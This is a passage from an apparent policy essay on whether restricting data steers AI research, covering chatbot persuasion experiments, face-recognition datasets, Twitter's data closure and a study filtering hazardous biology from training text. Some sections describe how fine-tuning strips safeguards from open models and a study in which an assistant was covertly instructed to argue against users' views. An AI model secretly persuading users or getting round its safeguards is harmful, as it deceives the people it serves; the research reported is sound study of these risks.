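| An instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 |
| Personal information about the participant | +0.4 |

The first estimate covers models that differ in computing power by a factor of more than 10,000. Among open models that the researchers had trained for conversation in the same way, the gain was slightly larger, at 1.8 points. Among commercial models, size had no reliable effect, probably because their developers had trained them so differently. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

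The researchers tried two kinds of further training to make models more persuasive. In one, they trained models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations, which barely helped. In the other, they trained a *reward model*, a second model that scores possible replies, on 56,283 conversations in which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved. At every turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies, and the reward model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older version of GPT-4o.

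The reward model is a form of behavioural prediction because it forecasts what someone will believe after reading a reply. Persuasion and prediction therefore overlap. But this model was trained on data from volunteers, and it could make a conversation more persuasive without any prior information about the participant.

Each chatbot also received one of eight instructions. The most persuasive instruction, to present facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Drawing out people's views before arguing and appealing to their moral values, which both pay closer attention to the listener, did worse than the plain instruction. Across the instructions, each additional factual claim went with a shift of about 0.3 points, though the claims were often less accurate. The newer version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 percent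 of its claims when told to use facts, compared with 78 percent under the other instructions.

### The small gain from personal information

Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's first rating and a written explanation of it. In the later experiments they added nine facts, including age, education, political party and trust in AI. They tested putting the information in the chatbot's instructions, using it in training, and giving it to the reward model. Personalization increased persuasion by an average of 0.43 points (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than a point. A rule that withheld all this information would reduce a shift of 9.4 points to about 9.0.

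However, a short questionnaire is much less informative than years of browsing and purchase records. The models without personal information could also read what participants wrote during the conversation. For example, someone who opposes a charge for driving into the city centre may explain that she works nights, when no buses run. The experiment measures the value of knowing such things *before* the conversation, and a profile is less useful to a chatbot that can ask.

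An earlier experiment seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated political and social questions for about ten minutes with either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent knew the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. With this information, GPT-4 had 81 percent higher odds than a human opponent of bringing people closer to its side. Without it, GPT-4's odds were 22 percent higher, a difference that could be due to chance. The same information did not detectably help human opponents.

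The paper originally reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal information than without it. In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in *Author Correction* because of a calculation error. The odds were 49 percent higher with the information, but the margin of error runs from 3 percent lower to 128 percent higher. Only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, too few to distinguish a large benefit from none. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, and the larger one is much better evidence about the size of the gain.

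If the benefit in the debates was real, the length of the messages could explain it. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences in each of three rounds, while the chatbots in the British experiments could present one argument after another. Suppose only one of ten good arguments for the driving charge would convince the night worker. Without knowing anything about her, a chatbot with room for one argument has a 10 percent chance of picking the right one, while a chatbot with room for nine has a 90 percent chance of including it. A fact about her could therefore help the first chatbot a lot. If this explanation is right, personal data should matter more in a text message or a short advertisement than in a long conversation. Researchers could test it by varying message length and how much the chatbot knows about the listener.

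### Persuading strangers better than experts can

More recent models have no prior relationship with the listener, yet they out-persuade skilled people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people across 18,978 conversations. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than they did.

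The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and spent a minute and a half on each, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made AI write as briefly and as slowly as the debaters, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had been coached with the help of the AI that beat them. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the groups that made more claims were also more persuasive. This is only a correlation, but together with the result of restricting the AI, it suggests that the advantage came from supplying a lot of information quickly.

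AI also did better than professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked with AI about the charity gave 21 pence more on average than those who chatted about something unrelated. Those who talked with canvassers about it gave 7 pence more than the unrelated-chat group, although the canvassers' firm had spent seven years raising money for the charity.

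However, among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Anyone who wants lasting influence would probably have to reach the same people repeatedly.

### Eight weeks with a familiar assistant

An assistant that people use every day might persuade them better than a stranger could, because it can reach them repeatedly and learn about them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this with 3,160 American voters in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own assistant and asked participants who already used AI to bring a summary of their preferences from their usual assistant. After four weeks of ordinary use, they secretly instructed the new assistant to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever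 the subject fitted the conversation.

Over eight weeks, the covert effort moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how much views vary between people. A single, openly persuasive conversation with a separate chatbot moved another group by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert effort would have moved about 1 percent of votes, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have moved 21 percent.

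The assistant seldom found an opening, raising basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations. Four in ten participants never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news to encourage it. Rarity doesn't explain the whole difference, because the estimated effect on people who did encounter the arguments was still only 0.068 standard deviations. The arguments they saw had a median length of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with few, but their views shifted no more.

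Velez and colleagues did not vary how much the assistant knew about people, so they can't say how much personal data contributed. Their results suggest that several weeks of familiarity cannot make up for the lack of a sustained argument. Covert persuasion also led participants to rate the assistant as more biased and made them less willing to keep using it.

Personalisation might matter more for how people use an assistant than for how well it argues. In *Tailored to you* (2026), 992 people asked language models for advice daily for five days. Some models remembered earlier conversations, some had answers from a questionnaire, and some had neither. Participants with personalised models differed from the others in how they sought advice and shared information. An assistant that gets people to confide in it could collect a lot of first-party data even if tracking is restricted.

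### Personal data can help find the audience

The chatbot experiments mostly measure what happens once a conversation has started, and researchers paid people to take part. A real campaign has to find people willing to talk to a chatbot, and tracking data could help with that even if it does little to make the arguments more persuasive. In the experiment on Meta, advertisers gained about a quarter fewer customers for the same money when the system chose the audience without purchase records.

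Suppose a charity advertises a chatbot, and one in five of the people who talk with it donate. When the charity targets its advertisements with tracking data, 200 of every 10,000 people who see them start a conversation, and 40 donate. If a rule bars it from using that data, the advertisements reach less interested people, so only 150 start a conversation and 30 donate. The rule cuts the number of donors by a quarter, even though one in five of the people who talk with the chatbot still donate. Restricting data can therefore reduce how many people a chatbot persuades without making it less persuasive.

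### The data that persuasion needs

Chatbots get their facts, arguments and fluent language from general text. The largest open model that Hackenburg and colleagues used was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). ATT does not apply to this text, and the GDPR covers only the personal data in it, such as a named person's medical history. A developer could delete all of that data and still have the arguments for and against a driving charge. Removing a whole subject from the text would be a different kind of restriction, which existing privacy rules do not require.

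To make a chatbot more persuasive than its general training makes it, developers also need records of conversations that show whether each person changed their mind. Privacy law covers these records if they can be linked to a person, and the GDPR gives political opinions special protection. But volunteers can consent, as all the participants in the British experiments did. Paying people for 56,283 nine-minute conversations at £12 an hour, the basic rate in the 2026 experiments, would cost about £100,000. A political party or a small company could afford that, so a shortage of tracking data would do little to stop them.

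Companies that run chatbots already have far more conversations, though the GDPR limits what they can do with them. Most of these records don't include a measure of persuasion, because nobody asked the users what they believed before and after each conversation. A company could ask a small group of users who agree to answer.

Data rules could affect chatbots that sell products more than those that argue about politics, because the best evidence that a sales pitch worked is a purchase. A shop that runs a chatbot in its own app can see who buys. If another company runs the chatbot, it may need the shop to report purchases, and ATT made those records harder to match to individuals. Losing them could slow the improvement of sales chatbots, much as it made Meta's advertisements less effective, but none of these experiments tested that.

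Companies are also starting to give chatbots richer personal data than researchers have tried. According to EMARKETER's *Meta expands use of off-site data to personalize feeds*, Meta has begun using other businesses' reports of people's activity to inform its AI's answers. Past purchases might help a chatbot sell things more than nine survey answers helped one argue about politics, so the small gain in the British experiments may not apply to shopping.

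If it does apply, restricting tracking data could encourage research on persuasion. In the two-capability model, a persuasive chatbot could replace page analysis as the alternative to predicting purchases. Research would then move towards persuasion if shops readily switch between targeted advertisements and sales chatbots. If shops mainly use targeted advertisements to bring customers to the chatbot, the two are complements, and the restriction would move research towards prediction instead. Someone who wants less of both kinds of research would need to know which case is closer to the truth before relying on data restrictions.

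## When data for one line of research is supplied or withheld

Privacy laws and tracking rules apply to many kinds of research at once, so their effect on any one capability is hard to isolate. But in a few cases, somebody has supplied or withheld the data for one field. Chinese police forces gave face recognition companies access to surveillance video, while Microsoft and others withdrew large collections of face photographs. Facebook and Twitter closed their data to academics. One group of researchers removed hazardous biology from the text they used to train language models.

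### Police video and Chinese face recognition

A face recognition system learns from many pictures of the same faces, taken from different angles and in different light. Chinese police forces collect huge numbers of such pictures from street cameras and hire private companies to process them. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) describes a 2018 contract in Heilongjiang province for a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images.

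They asked whether companies that got more of this data went on to develop more products for private customers, such as shops. They matched 7,837 Chinese companies that make face recognition software to a database of nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. To measure output, they used the official register in which Chinese companies must record new software and major upgrades. They trained a model to sort the products by intended customer. It was right only about 72 percent of the time, so the count of commercial products is rough, but the results held when they kept only the products classified with higher confidence.

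Beraja and colleagues compared companies that had all won police contracts. Comparing winners with non-winners would have shown little about the effect of data, because winners tend to be larger and older. They called a company's first police contract "data-rich" if the area had more surveillance cameras per person than the median area, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. Both kinds of contract bring money, prestige and an important customer, so a difference in later output should mainly reflect the difference in video data.

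Over three years, companies with data-rich contracts released about 1.9 more commercial products than companies with data-scarce ones, after allowing for their earlier output (margin of error about 0.8 to 2.9). That is about 20 percent of what they had released before the contract. They also released 2.9 more products for government, so the police work did not crowd out the commercial work. The gap in output between the two groups had not been widening before the contracts.

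However, most of the growth occurred whether the contract was data-rich or data-scarce. Commercial output rose by about 7.7 products after a data-rich contract and 5.8 after a data-scarce one. Some of this shared growth may also come from data, since even areas with few cameras have some video.

Areas with many cameras might also be richer, and their contracts might pay more or involve different work. Beraja and colleagues adjusted for local income, the contract's value and the tasks it specified, and the estimate barely changed. To test whether prestige explained the result, they looked at companies whose parent had already won a government contract through another subsidiary. Customers learn little about such a company from one more contract, but the video is just as useful to it. Data-rich contracts still led these companies to produce more commercial software. The result also held when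 they left out Beijing and Shanghai, where political connections may matter most, and when they left out contracts in a company's home province.

They had no direct measure of how much video each company received, so they inferred it from the number of cameras. They also warn that giving data to chosen companies could discourage others from entering the market, in which case the industry as a whole would gain less than the chosen companies did.

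All of these companies already worked on face recognition, so the study shows that more data increased the volume of research within that field, but not whether it drew anyone in from other fields. An earlier draft, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021), put the finding into a model of directed technical change, but that doesn't replace observing companies that could have built something else.

The study shows that data collected for one purpose can help with another. In an example from the paper, a company adapts what it learned from police video to follow shoppers around a store and predict what they will buy. The GDPR's purpose limitation is meant to restrict this kind of reuse. But Beraja and colleagues point out that a company barred from reusing the video may still be able to use an algorithm trained on it, so a rule that covers only the data can leave the company with much of the benefit.

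### Face photographs that stayed in circulation

The same problem appeared when the owners of public face datasets tried to withdraw them. In April 2019, Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of 10 million photographs of about 100,000 people, after critics objected to how it had gathered and shared them. The creators of DukeMTMC, a set of videos for tracking people across several cameras, took it down the same month.

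Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, checked about a fifth of the papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M or something derived from it, and about the same share for DukeMTMC. Among papers published in 2020, the year after both datasets were withdrawn, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC. If the unchecked papers were similar, the totals would be about 270 and 365.

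Researchers had several ways to keep using MS-Celeb-1M. The full collection was still on a file-sharing service and in an internet archive. Five derived datasets still offered its images, and some were better than the original because they had been cleaned up. Another 20 online repositories offered models trained on it, which people could use without the photographs.

The licence had forbidden redistribution, but it disappeared from the official website along with the data. Microsoft told the press that it had removed the collection "because the research challenge is over", which gave people who had copies no reason to stop using them. Peng and colleagues think a clear statement that people should no longer use the data might have done more to discourage its use.

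Withdrawals have since become common. *Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 large datasets for training face recognition. Their creators no longer distribute ten of them, and another three were never public. One of the three still available, MS1MV2, is a cleaned version of MS-Celeb-1M, the best-known withdrawn dataset.

One of the three private collections belongs to Facebook and has 500 million images of 10 million people, fifty times as many images as MS-Celeb-1M. A company with a collection like that loses nothing when a public dataset is withdrawn.

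### How close synthetic faces have come

Researchers who wanted to avoid the withdrawn photographs began to train models on pictures of people who don't exist. A generator invents a face and produces many images of it with different poses, lighting and expressions. The images must vary enough to challenge the model but still look like one person. Early generators had difficulty doing both.

In the usual test, a system judges whether the two photographs in each pair show the same person. Half the pairs match, so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. The table shows average accuracy after training on different image collections. The figure for SynFace comes from *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), and the rest come from the review by Borsukiewicz and colleagues.

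| Training images | Type | Available to the public | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynFace (2021) | Synthetic | Yes | 74.75% |
| CemiFace (2024) | Synthetic | Yes | 93.22% |
| Vec2Face (2024) | Synthetic | Yes | 93.52% |
| CASIA-WebFace (2014) | Real | Withdrawn | 94.70% |
| VIGFace (2024) | Synthetic | No | 94.91% |
| VariFace (2024) | Synthetic | No | 95.67% |

In 1,000 pairs, a system trained on SynFace would make about 250 mistakes, one trained on Vec2Face about 65, and one trained on the real photographs 53. The best synthetic collections do better than the real one, but their creators have not released them.

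However, CASIA-WebFace is an easy comparison because it has only half a million images, a thousandth as many as Facebook's private collection. The table shows that synthetic faces can replace a modest public dataset, which is what most academics lost, but not whether they can replace the largest companies' collections.

Synthetic faces also haven't removed the need for real ones. Most generators learn what faces look like from photographs of real people, and Borsukiewicz and colleagues say one problem still to solve is that an invented face may resemble one of those people too closely. But fewer people now need the photographs, because one team can train a generator on them and then give everyone else millions of synthetic images. The public version of Vec2Face has 15 million.

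Even researchers who trained only on synthetic faces had to measure accuracy on real ones, until *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether synthetic faces would give the same results. The study ran 24 existing models on 12 synthetic datasets and 7 real ones. On the two best synthetic sets, the models ranked in nearly the same order of accuracy as on real photographs (an average rank correlation of about 0.87, where 1 would be identical). Agreement was weaker under the strictest standard, which allows no false matches between different people. Many of the 24 models had been trained on versions of MS-Celeb-1M, which Microsoft had withdrawn seven years before the paper appeared.

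Ranking models is also easier than setting one up for use. An automatic border gate scores how closely each traveller's face matches their passport photo, and somebody has to decide what score is high enough. *On the Use of Synthetic Data for Threshold Calibration in Face Recognition* (2026) notes that synthetic and real faces still produce different scores. An operator who chose the cut-off using synthetic faces could turn away too many real travellers or let too many impostors through.

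The 2025 review attributes much of this progress to the loss of real datasets. That is plausible and fits the prediction that scarcity encourages data-saving methods. But image generators improved dramatically over the same years for reasons unrelated to face recognition, and researchers would surely have tried them on faces anyway. Whatever the cause, researchers kept the same goal and found another source of pictures. Anyone who hoped the withdrawals would slow face recognition would be disappointed, because copies of the datasets survived and a newcomer can now train a decent system without collecting any photographs.

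### Social media data that outsiders lost

Academics who study social media depended on the platforms' APIs, which let outside software request posts and other records in bulk. Facebook sharply restricted its API in 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of its users' data. Twitter (now X) ended free access in 2023, and Reddit followed with similar limits. *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) recounts that in 2024 Meta announced the end of CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts.

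Twitter matters most for research because so many people had studied it. Before it closed access to its data, nearly two-thirds of the papers in one analysis used that data, although Twitter was only the 12th most used social network, according to Times Higher Education's *Researchers concerned as tech giants choke off access to data*. Only one in ten looked at Facebook, the largest. The availability of Twitter's data was evidently already steering academics towards studying it.

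An academic could once download a million tweets a month for free, but the same number now costs $5,000, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025). The top level of access costs $42,000 a month.

In *RIP Twitter API*, Murtfeldt, Alterman and colleagues (2024) searched academic databases for studies that used Twitter data. The number had risen every year since 2006, then fell by 13 percent in 2023. Their first count stopped on 12 December 2023, before the databases could have listed all of that year's studies, but a revised version from October 2025, which covers 33,306 studies, also shows a 13 percent drop. According to the revision, median growth in earlier years was 25 percent, so the 2023 total was about 30 percent lower than it would have been if growth had continued at that rate.

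That estimate of the early damage is probably too high, since growth tends to slow as a field matures and the end of the pandemic would have reduced demand for studies of tweets about it. The later damage could be worse, because papers take a year or more to write and publish, and Murtfeldt and colleagues assume that many studies published since the closure used tweets collected before it.

Twitter studies can also decline without an equal decline in social media research. snurb.info's *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API* (2024) reports that Megan Brown surveyed 168 research groups and found that about 60 percent of their projects had stalled, ended or moved elsewhere, many of them to TikTok, Reddit and YouTube. Columbia Journalism Review reports a survey of 167 researchers, quite possibly the same one, that counted more than 100 such projects. A researcher who studies how rumours spread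 can do much the same work on another network, as long as that network's data stays available.

Some research is harder to move to another platform. A researcher who wants to detect automated accounts on Twitter needs examples of what those accounts do there now. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* reports that outsiders can still use old collections but can't reliably check whether their detectors work on today's accounts. Twitter also threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the data they already had. By closing off its data, Twitter has probably weakened outsiders' detectors, which protect people from manipulation.

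The platforms themselves kept access to their data. When Facebook restricted outside access in 2018, a group of scholars argued in an open letter (*Facebook shuts the gate after the horse has bolted*, Internet Policy Review) that the change would "lock out third parties" and strengthen the company's control of data as much as it protected privacy. Nobody has measured the platforms' internal research before and after the restrictions, but Meta's later work on advertising shows that at least one platform kept improving its predictions of user behavior.

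Official research programmes have restored some access, but with systematic gaps. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), Meta has included only public accounts above a minimum number of followers, and has set a higher minimum for data that researchers can fully download. Researchers can therefore learn little from this data about what ordinary users post to each other.

Closing the data redirected research only among people who had no data of their own. It mostly hindered the people who study the predictors, which should worry anyone who restricts access to discourage behavioural prediction.

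### Removing hazardous biology from training text

A developer who trains a language model has much more control, because they choose the text it learns from. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether this control can keep a model from learning one subject, biology that could help someone cause an outbreak. They trained several otherwise identical models, some on ordinary text and some on text without that material. Because only the training text differed, this is the cleanest evidence in any of these cases that withholding data changes what a model can do.

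They listed terms common in scientific papers on hazardous topics and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strictest version of the filter deleted every flagged document, including plenty of harmless biology. This removed 8.4 percent of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4 percent in a final stage that used more specialised text. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the documents flagged in the final stage and restored those it classified as safe, so only about 5 percent were lost. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

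The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with a public set of questions about facts related to the danger but not dangerous in themselves. The filtered models did no better than chance when they could not see a list of possible answers. They did somewhat better when they could, but still worse than the unfiltered model.

Filtering had only minor effects on the models' general ability, as measured by tests of common sense, reading, academic subjects from law to physics, and school and college biology. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss outside biology, but they caution that standard tests could miss other side effects of removing so much text.

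The missing knowledge was also hard to restore. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, and this usually defeats safeguards added after the original training within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject. Training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either.

O'Brien and colleagues think getting good material would be a bigger obstacle than the 10,000 steps themselves, since someone equipped to do a hundred could easily do more. The test questions and accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to create, and they cover fairly harmless facts. A person trying to rebuild the missing knowledge would need expert help to choose the right texts.

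But the filtered models still did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, because they had learned to read scientific text from the rest of their training data. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore make up for much of what its developer removed. O'Brien and colleagues added a second safeguard that made the models worse at using such passages, but no combination of safeguards they tried withstood every attack.

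The experiment was also limited by its models, which were small and weak by the standards of 2025, and by its questions, which tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to carry out a dangerous project. Several leading companies had said by then that they filtered their training text, but none had published enough detail for outsiders to judge how well the filtering worked.

### Could the same method make a model less persuasive?

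Filtering has worked much less well against bad behaviour than against specific facts. Other researchers removed abusive and other harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific facts appear in few documents, which a developer can find and delete, while a model can pick up a tendency such as rudeness, which requires no exact knowledge, from all kinds of text. The model may even need to have seen bad behaviour to recognise and avoid it.

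Persuasion seems more like rudeness than virology here, because a developer can't separate the text that makes a chatbot persuasive from the rest of the training data. A chatbot trained without any documents about driving charges might argue badly about them, but only until someone gave it a leaflet on the subject. To remove the ability to persuade, the developer would have to delete so much text that the chatbot would be useless for other purposes.

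Behavioural prediction is in between. Records of what a particular person bought last month are specific and easy to leave out, and the experiment at Alibaba suggests that leaving them out makes recommendations much worse. But as with the biology, a model trained without a customer's purchases can still use them if a shop supplies them with the request. A rule would therefore have to cover data supplied at the time of use as well as data used in training.

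### Keeping the data for trusted users

The same weakness could be useful to a company that runs its model on its own servers. Vaccine researchers have good reasons to ask about dangerous viruses, but a model trained without material on the subject can't help them. O'Brien and colleagues propose that a company could leave the hazardous material out of training, keep it in a separate database, and let the model consult the database only when answering trusted users, such as researchers at a known laboratory. A student would use the same model without access to the database.

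This is a form of tiered access, in which the sensitivity of the data determines who may use it. It has an advantage over giving a model the knowledge and telling it to refuse most people, because a model without the knowledge can reveal little even if someone gets past its refusals. The company could also cut off a user later, which it can't do once people have downloaded a model that contains the knowledge.

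The arrangement depends on the company checking its users properly, and on hazardous texts being hard to find elsewhere. If anyone can find them with a web search, keeping them in a restricted database achieves little. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the model also adds less to the danger in that case, because a person could read the same pages without it. The arrangement doesn't work at all for open models, since users can attach whatever documents they have.

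Researchers already practise a simple kind of tiered access. Only people who register and apply can get the hazardous-topic papers used to compile the filter's list of terms. O'Brien and colleagues published their models but withheld the text they had filtered out, because a ready-made collection would save an attacker the work of finding it. Some creators of synthetic faces also require users to request access, though for face recognition this restriction came years too late.

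### What made the data hard to replace

The four cases differ in who held the data, whether copies could do the same job, and what else researchers could use.

| Data | Who controlled it | Usefulness of copies | Substitutes | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese police video | Local police | Trained algorithms could be reused | Few private sources | More products in the same field |
| Face photographs | Public datasets' creators, but only at first | Stayed useful for years | Synthetic faces | New method, same capability |
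| Twitter posts | One company | Went out of date | Other networks, for some questions | Outsiders moved or stopped |
| Hazardous biology text | The model's developer | Useful if supplied later | Costly to assemble again | Lost knowledge, general ability kept |

A single party's control over the data was not enough to change what got built. Twitter controlled its posts completely, but most of the researchers it shut out could study similar questions about another network. The creators of the face datasets lost control once the first person downloaded a copy.

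How fast the data ages may matter as much as who holds it. People's faces change slowly, so photographs from 2016 can still train a recognition system in 2026. Automated accounts change their behaviour within months, so a detector trained on tweets from 2022 may be no use against them. Tracking data also ages quickly. A record that someone looked at tents last week helps predict a purchase this week, but will be much less useful next year. Leaked or leftover copies would therefore do less to defeat a rule on tracking data than they did to defeat the withdrawal of face photographs.

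Substitutes are the bigger problem for such a rule. The biology experiment worked because the missing facts were in a small, recognisable part of the text and the models could not work them out from the rest. Tracking data is easier to replace because many companies can use first-party data instead. A rule would have to cover that data too to have an effect like the biology filter's.

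## Restricting data compared with taxing revenue or banning uses

A government that wants less research on predicting and influencing people could restrict data, tax the revenue companies make from predictions, or ban some uses of those predictions. Which policy makes sense depends partly on why the government thinks companies are researching the wrong things.

### Why a market might fund the wrong research

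Two theoretical papers by Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar describe how trade in personal data can harm people. *Too Much Data* (2022) starts from the fact that one person's data reveals something about others. Suppose Clara would want €20 to tell an app how much she drinks. If her friends, who drink about as much as she does, have already told it how much they drink, the app can guess her answer fairly well. Keeping quiet then protects very little of her privacy, so she might accept €2. When many people are in Clara's position, data becomes too cheap and companies collect too much of it.

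*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025) models how a platform uses data when it offers a user one product after another. Some products are "glossy", meaning they look better than they are, and the user discovers their quality only gradually. The platform uses data to learn which products are glossy. If the gloss wears off quickly, as with a phone charger that breaks within a week, the platform does best by offering good products, and the user benefits from its knowledge. If the gloss lasts, as with a useless food supplement, the platform can earn more from bad products that look good. A wider range of products makes this worse, because it gives the platform more glossy products to choose from.

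Neither paper measures how common these harms are. The two harms also call for different remedies. If data is too cheap, a rule that raises its price is the right kind of correction, whether or not it redirects research. If the problem is manipulation, raising the price helps only if it makes the platform worse at spotting gloss.

*Privacy Regulation and Innovation Policy* (Lev-Aretz and Strandburg, 2020) directly addresses which kinds of innovation companies pursue. A company chooses projects by what customers will pay and how much of the return it can keep from rivals. Suppose a shopping app's engineers could build either a clearer page for comparing products or a model that predicts purchases from the app's private records, and customers value the two equally. Rivals can copy the page within weeks, but they can't copy the model without the records, so the company will build the model.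 Lev-Aretz and Strandburg argue that inventions based on large private stores of personal data tend to be rewarded too much, whereas the usual worry is that imitators leave inventors with too little reward.

In *The Urgent Need to Tax Digital Advertising*, Acemoglu and Johnson make the broader complaint that companies put too much research into automation, surveillance and addictive products, and too little into tools that help workers. This is partly a judgement about what technology is for, and they don't estimate how far the current mix of research is from the right one.

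### Can officials choose better?

Even if markets steer AI development badly, officials might do worse. They seldom know which research will prove useful, and one method often has several uses. A model that predicts what a customer will buy can also detect a thief using her card. Lev-Aretz and Strandburg quote the Internet Association, a trade group, which warned in 2014 that legislation on "big data" could hold back technologies "before they even develop". They also cite Thierer and Hagemann, who argued that data rules for driverless cars would raise costs for small companies and keep useful inventions from consumers.

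The GDPR's record partly supports this objection. The drug companies most exposed to the law ran fewer trials, while online tracking largely recovered within a year. A government that had passed the law to discourage profiling would have done a poor job of steering. Path dependence also makes such mistakes harder to correct, because research that moves away from an area for long enough may not return.

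Lev-Aretz and Strandburg reply that the effect of a rule depends on its design. They expect good regulation to redirect innovation more than reduce it, and think some privacy rules could even increase innovation by weakening the advantage of companies that hoard data. Their argument doesn't show that legislators will design the rules well.

However, officials need to know less for some policies than for others. If they subsidise page analysis, they have to pick the replacement for behavioural prediction themselves. If they tax advertising, they only have to judge that there is too much of it, and companies can then look for the best alternative. A ban requires officials to know which uses cause harm and to describe them precisely enough for a court.

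### One company under different policies

Suppose a company's prediction project brings in 100 a year in revenue and costs 60, including 10 for data, leaving a profit of 40. The same team could instead write software that plans deliveries for shops, which would make a profit of 35. The table shows how several policies would affect the prediction project. None of them affects the delivery software.

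| Policy | Revenue | Costs | Profit | What the team works on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | 40 | Prediction |
| Data costs 22% more | 100 | 62.2 | 37.8 | Prediction |
| 10% tax on revenue | 90 | 60 | 30 | Deliveries |
| Data costs 22% more, and worse predictions cut revenue by 10% | 90 | 62.2 | 27.8 | Deliveries |
| Ban on uses that bring in 3% of revenue | 97 | 60 | 37 | Prediction |
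| Ban on uses that bring in half of revenue | 50 | 60 | −10 | Deliveries |

The 22 percent increase in the cost of data is the average that Demirer and colleagues estimated for European firms after the GDPR. An increase of that size would not make the team switch projects, because data is a small part of the project's costs. Data would have to become more than 50 percent more expensive to make the team switch, while a tax on revenue would only have to exceed 5 percent.

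A tax on profit would not have the same effect. After a 25 percent tax, prediction would still make more than the delivery software, 30 compared with 26.25, so the team would keep working on prediction.

A data rule can be as powerful as the tax if it also makes the predictions worse, as ATT did at first. But if someone then invents a data-saving method that restores the lost revenue, the company can make 37.8 from prediction again, and the team goes back to it. Data-saving methods do less to undo the tax, because even one that halved the company's spending on data would raise its profit from prediction only to 35, no more than it makes from the delivery software.

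A company has more reason to invent such a method for getting around a data rule when its alternatives are poor. Here the company can switch to the delivery software, so returning to prediction would raise its profit by only 2.8 a year. If the delivery software made just 20, the company would stay with prediction after losing the data, and a method that restored the lost revenue would be worth 10 a year.

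The team is easy to move in this example because the delivery software is almost as profitable as its first choice. If the software made a profit of only 10, the wide ban would be the only policy in the table that made the team switch. Meta may be in that position, since it is hard to think of another use for its engineers that would pay as well as advertising.

### A tax on digital advertising

Acemoglu and Johnson propose a much higher tax, 50 percent of digital advertising revenue above $500 million a year. It would start in the United States, and they hope other democracies will follow. They expected Meta to earn $138 billion from advertising in 2024, so if every country had adopted the tax, Meta would have owed about $69 billion.

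The aim is to make platforms get their revenue from subscriptions instead. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that a platform that sells advertising has to hold people's attention, and that material which makes them angry or envious does this well. As an example of how this directs research, they cite YouTube, which brought in a team from Google Brain, its parent company's AI division, in 2015 to improve its recommendations. People watched for longer, but the new algorithms also led more of them towards extreme material.

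They would tax revenue rather than profit because multinational companies can easily move profits to tax havens. The example of the invented company suggests another reason, since a general tax on profit doesn't change which project pays best.

The economist Paul Romer had already proposed a progressive tax on digital advertising revenue, but mainly to reduce the power of the largest companies. According to Brookings' *What is a digital ad tax*, Romer's version would exempt the first $5 billion and then raise the rate in steps. A company with $20 billion in revenue could avoid the tax by splitting into four, which is the kind of response Romer wants. Under the Acemoglu and Johnson plan, it would have to split into forty. Acemoglu and Johnson don't regard break-ups as a solution, because smaller companies with the same business model would keep doing the same things.

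A tax on all digital advertising applies at the same rate whether or not the advertising uses personal data. Suppose the invented company's alternative is page analysis, which earns 80 from advertisers and costs 45, for the same profit of 35. A 10 percent tax on revenue would leave prediction with a profit of 30 and page analysis with 27, so the team would stay with prediction. A data rule would be better at moving research to page analysis, which doesn't need the data. To get the same result from a tax, legislators would have to set a higher rate for advertisements that use personal profiles, and then check how companies had chosen each advertisement.

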